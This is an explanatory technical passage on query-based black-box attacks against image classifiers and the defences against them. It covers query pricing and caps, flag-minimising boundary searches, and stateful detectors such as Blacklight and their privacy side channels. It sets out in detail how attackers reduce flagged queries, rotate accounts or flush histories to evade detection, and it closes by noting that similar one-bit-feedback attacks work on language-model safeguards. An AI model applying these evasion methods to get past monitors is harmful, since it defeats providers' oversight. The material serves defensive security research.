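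## Limiting and monitoring repeated queries

A spammer who resubmits a message until the filter misclassifies it leaves a series of near-identical queries in the provider's records. The provider can charge for queries, cap their number or search its records for such series. These measures hinder the attacker more when each response reveals less, because the attacker then needs more queries.

### Prices and caps

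The median attacks by Ilyas and colleagues would cost about \$28 with full scores, \$119 with the top label and its score, and \$6,480 with the label alone, at Clarifai's 2018 price of \$2.40 per 1,000 queries and ignoring the free ones. Rate limits also slow the attacker. The table shows how long one account would need to send the same queries under two such limits. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that Google's Cloud Vision service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) notes that X allowed each account 2,400 posts a day.

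| Response | Median queries | Time at 1,800 a minute | Time at 2,400 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 11,550 | 6 minutes | 5 days |
| Top label with its score | 49,624 | 28 minutes | 21 days |
| Top label only | 2.7 million | 25 hours | 3 years |

If a provider capped each customer at 20,000 queries, the attack that uses full scores would still succeed on more than half of the images. The attack that uses only labels needs 2,500 queries for each gradient estimate, so it would have to stop after eight steps.

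These figures are only illustrative, because later attacks need far fewer queries. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran targeted HopSkipJump attacks on an ImageNet classifier that returned only labels. The attacks took a median of 12,625 queries, which would cost about \$30 at the same price, though the limit on changes to the image was different. For untargeted attacks, which are easier, Debenedetti and colleagues measured a median of 328 queries with RayS, or less than a dollar. A cap low enough to stop that attack would also block any legitimate business that needs to classify a few hundred photographs.

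### When some queries cost more than others

On a platform that screens uploads for forbidden content, the fee may be the smallest part of the attacker's cost. The platform flags every attempt that the classifier still recognises as forbidden, and repeated flags can get the account suspended. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore measure the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

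where $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one. Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations, while a user can upload 1,000 photographs to one album. From such rules, they estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one.

They first counted the flags that existing label-only attacks would raise on ResNet-50, treating each image's original class as forbidden. The attacks were untargeted and ran until the median change to the images fell to an $L_2$ distance of 10 or an $L_\infty$ distance of 8/255.

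| Attack | Distance | Median queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | $L_2$ | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | $L_2$ | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | $L_2$ | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | $L_2$ | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | $L_\infty$ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | $L_\infty$ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Score-based attacks usually start from the original image, so the platform would flag every query before the first success. They may still raise fewer flags in total. Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries on the same type of network, though with a looser bound, and an attack of that length would raise only ten flags.

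An attacker can reduce the number of flags by searching for the boundary differently. Suppose the line from an unflagged image to the original has 1,000 steps. Binary search takes 10 queries, and the platform flags about five of them, so the attacker learns about 2 bits per flag. A line search starts at the unflagged end and moves one step at a time until the first flag. It can take 1,000 queries, but it yields all 10 bits for a single flag. A search in two stages, first with steps about 32 times as long, needs at most about 64 queries and two flags. (The "eggs" in the paper's title come from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with few eggs to break.)

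This doesn't help with the randomly perturbed copies of a boundary point that HopSkipJump sends. About half of them fall on the flagged side, and the attacker can't tell in advance which ones.

Debenedetti and colleagues built the idea into several attacks and ran each on 500 images per task. The tasks were ordinary ImageNet classification, telling dogs from everything else, and detecting indecent images. Their version of RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries to reach a median change of 8/255, less than half as many as the original. On ImageNet, a two-stage version used 44% fewer flagged queries and 8% fewer unflagged queries than the original.

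They also attacked a commercial detector of indecent images, using 200 images. The new version needed 311 queries to reach a median change of 32/255, and the detector flagged 79 of them. The original needed 225 queries, but the detector flagged 172. If a platform with this detector banned an account after seven flags, the new version would use up about 12 accounts and the original about 25. These account numbers are estimates because the detector didn't penalise flagged queries.

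The gains were much less useful for $L_2$ attacks. The modified HopSkipJump reduced the flagged queries on ImageNet from 953 to about 610 but raised the unflagged ones from about 800 to 1.1 million. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that so many unflagged queries also use up an attacker's resources. In their example, an attacker on X loses an account after ten flags and opens another whenever one reaches its daily limit of 2,400 posts. A hundred flags then use up 10 accounts, but the million unflagged posts that go with them require about 400.

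The example assumes the attacker can't wait until the next day. With the ImageNet counts above, the flags would use up about 61 accounts, and 61 accounts used in parallel could send all 1.1 million queries in about eight days. Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on how much the attacker values time.

Salmani and colleagues' own method adjusts to the ratio of the two costs. If a flagged query costs $c$ times as much as an unflagged one, the attacker next tests the point $1/(c+1)$ of the way from the unflagged end of the interval to the flagged end. With equal costs this is ordinary binary search, and with $c = 3$ the attacker tests a quarter of the way along. The method also moves HopSkipJump's random copies towards the unflagged side and gives the rarer flagged responses more weight. Salmani and colleagues report improvements of up to 40% in some settings.

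Neither method makes an attack hard to notice. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. The number of queries matters less to an attacker with a good surrogate model, because a transfer attack needs no queries before the attacker submits the finished image.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A provider can also look for attacks whose individual queries seem harmless by storing a compressed version of each query and comparing new queries with the stored ones. If a new query is too similar to earlier ones, the provider treats it as part of an attack. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), these defenses differ mainly in how they compress the query images.

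Chen and colleagues trained a small network $E$ to turn each image into 256 numbers, so that images that look alike get similar numbers even if one is slightly rotated or brighter. For each query $x$, their detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account, $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(50)}$, and raises an alarm if

$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\left\|E(x)-E(x_{(j)})\right\|_2 < \tau$$

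The threshold $\tau$ was set to flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if these arrived in random order. After an alarm, the provider cancels the account and clears its history.

In tests of targeted label-only attacks with an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.05, NES took an average of 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms per adversarial example, while the Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms. Both attacks still succeeded every time, because the test let the attacker continue from a new account after each alarm.

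In both cases, the detector raised an alarm about once every 51 queries. It needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so it caught nearly every account at the first opportunity. In effect, it limits each account to about 50 similar queries, while a customer who sends varied images faces no limit. The protection therefore depends on how much a new account costs the attacker, which the provider can raise by requiring a credit card or phone number.

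Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who disguised the similarity between their queries. The most effective of these attacks succeeded 76% of the time and set off 97 alarms on average. If the defense stores the last 10,000 queries from each account, such an attacker could avoid alarms on a single account by sending unrelated images to push out the old queries. At \$1.50 per 1,000 queries, this would raise the cost of one adversarial example from about \$20 to \$1,500, even if the attacker knew exactly when an alarm was coming. Switching to new accounts would be cheaper if they cost less than about \$15 each.

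The detector does not protect against an attacker who will accept any error. The classifier in these tests was right on 92% of images, so an attacker submitting unrelated photographs would need about 13 on average to find a mistake.

### One history for all accounts

Blacklight, the detector by Li and colleagues, compares each query with those from every account, so opening new accounts doesn't reset the history. It works as follows:

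1. Round the pixel values in steps of 50 brightness levels, which removes most tiny changes.
2. Put the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for large images.
3. Convert each run into a number with a cryptographic hash function and a secret random value, so that attackers can't calculate the result themselves.
4. Keep 50 of these numbers, chosen by numerical order, as the image's fingerprint.
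5. Flag the query if more than 25 of the 50 match the fingerprint of any earlier query.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs. Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of them, so two nearly identical images usually have nearly identical fingerprints.

Li and colleagues tested five targeted attacks on four image collections. ECO, like NES, can use scores, but it doesn't estimate a gradient. These are the results for ImageNet:

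| Attack | Feedback | Queries before the first alarm | Share of queries flagged | Median queries without Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO | scores | 2 | 99.9% | 3,066 |
| NES | scores | 3 | 97.6% | 10,213 |
| NES | labels | 6 | 95.2% | over 100,000 |
| HopSkipJump | labels | 7 | 98.3% | 12,625 |
| Boundary Attack | labels | 48 | 94.9% | 69,509 |

Blacklight detected every attack on all four datasets, with false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of legitimate queries. When it rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. This is weaker evidence for Blacklight in the case of NES with labels, which failed on more than half of the ImageNet images even without a defence.

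Li and colleagues also ran the detector by Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10. It flagged less than 2% of the attack queries, and persistent attackers succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. The share is low because the detector clears its history after each alarm, so it can flag at most one query in 51. The detector therefore fails against attackers who can replace accounts cheaply. Chen and colleagues had already measured how many accounts an attack would use.

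A detector this fast catches attacks that use scores as early as attacks that use labels, so the number of queries an attack needs hardly matters. With a less reliable detector, giving weaker feedback helps the provider more. On ResNet-50, Square Attack with scores needs a median of 11 queries, and ADBA-md with labels needs a median of 273. If a detector caught each query with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, it would miss an attack of 11 queries 90% of the time but one of 273 queries only 6% of the time. Chen and colleagues likewise report some evidence that a service that returns scores may be harder to defend.

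### False alarms and storage

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a service that receives a million honest queries a day would still flag 1,000 of them. If the provider bans flagged accounts, it could lose a customer with each false alarm. Li and colleagues prefer to reject only the flagged query, so a false alarm causes an honest user one failed request.

The false alarm rate could also be higher on real traffic than in these tests, which used collections of separate photographs. Honest users may upload several frames from the same burst, or the same popular picture. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that detectors comparing queries one pair at a time can raise false alarms when honest queries are very similar.

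A more sensitive threshold detects more attacks but also causes more false alarms. When Li and colleagues tripled the amount by which attackers could change CIFAR-10 images, Blacklight detected only 55% of HopSkipJump attacks. Lowering the threshold from more than 25 matching numbers to more than 15 raised detection to 70%, but also raised the false-alarm rate to 0.74%, or 7,400 alarms per million honest queries.

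Storage is a smaller problem. Li and colleagues estimate that the fingerprints of a million queries take up about 2 gigabytes. The provider can delete them every day or two, which also limits how long it keeps data about its users. An attacker could stop at each rejection and continue after the next deletion, but HopSkipJump would then need an average of 1,092 deletions to succeed on CIFAR-10, or about three years of daily deletions.

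### What a rejection reveals

A rejection gives the attacker no label, but it shows that the provider has seen a similar query. If all accounts share one query history, that query may have come from someone else. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) tested this on Blacklight's method with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that simulated users had submitted and 1,000 that they hadn't. By uploading all 2,000 and watching for rejections, they identified every submitted image with no false positives. Someone who already had a copy of a private photograph could use this to check whether its owner had sent it to the service.

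Hashing the images doesn't prevent this, because the response alone reveals the match. Keeping a separate query history for each account would prevent it, but an attacker could then spread the queries over many accounts. The researchers suggest that a random threshold on the number of similar earlier queries might help, though they didn't test it.

An attacker can also learn from when an account is cancelled. Chen and colleagues calculate that each cancellation could reveal about 5.6 bits of information about their secret similarity network. If the provider waited until the account's query count reached the next power of two, each cancellation would reveal at most 4.4 bits. But the delay would let the attacker send more queries from each account, so an attack might need only half as many accounts.

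The provider could hide the alarm entirely by continuing to answer with misleading results. Li and colleagues considered this but chose to reject the queries instead, because inventing suitable answers takes more computation and the provider must avoid giving the attacker correct ones. An honest user who set off a false alarm would also receive a wrong answer without knowing it.

Attackers who adapted to these detectors later defeated several of them, as *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) proposes examining both how similar the queries are and how the model's results change over a series of them.

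Language-model safeguards face the same difficulty, because a user can usually see whether the system blocked a request. In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported successful attacks on deployed safeguards using one bit of feedback per query and recommended monitoring across interactions.
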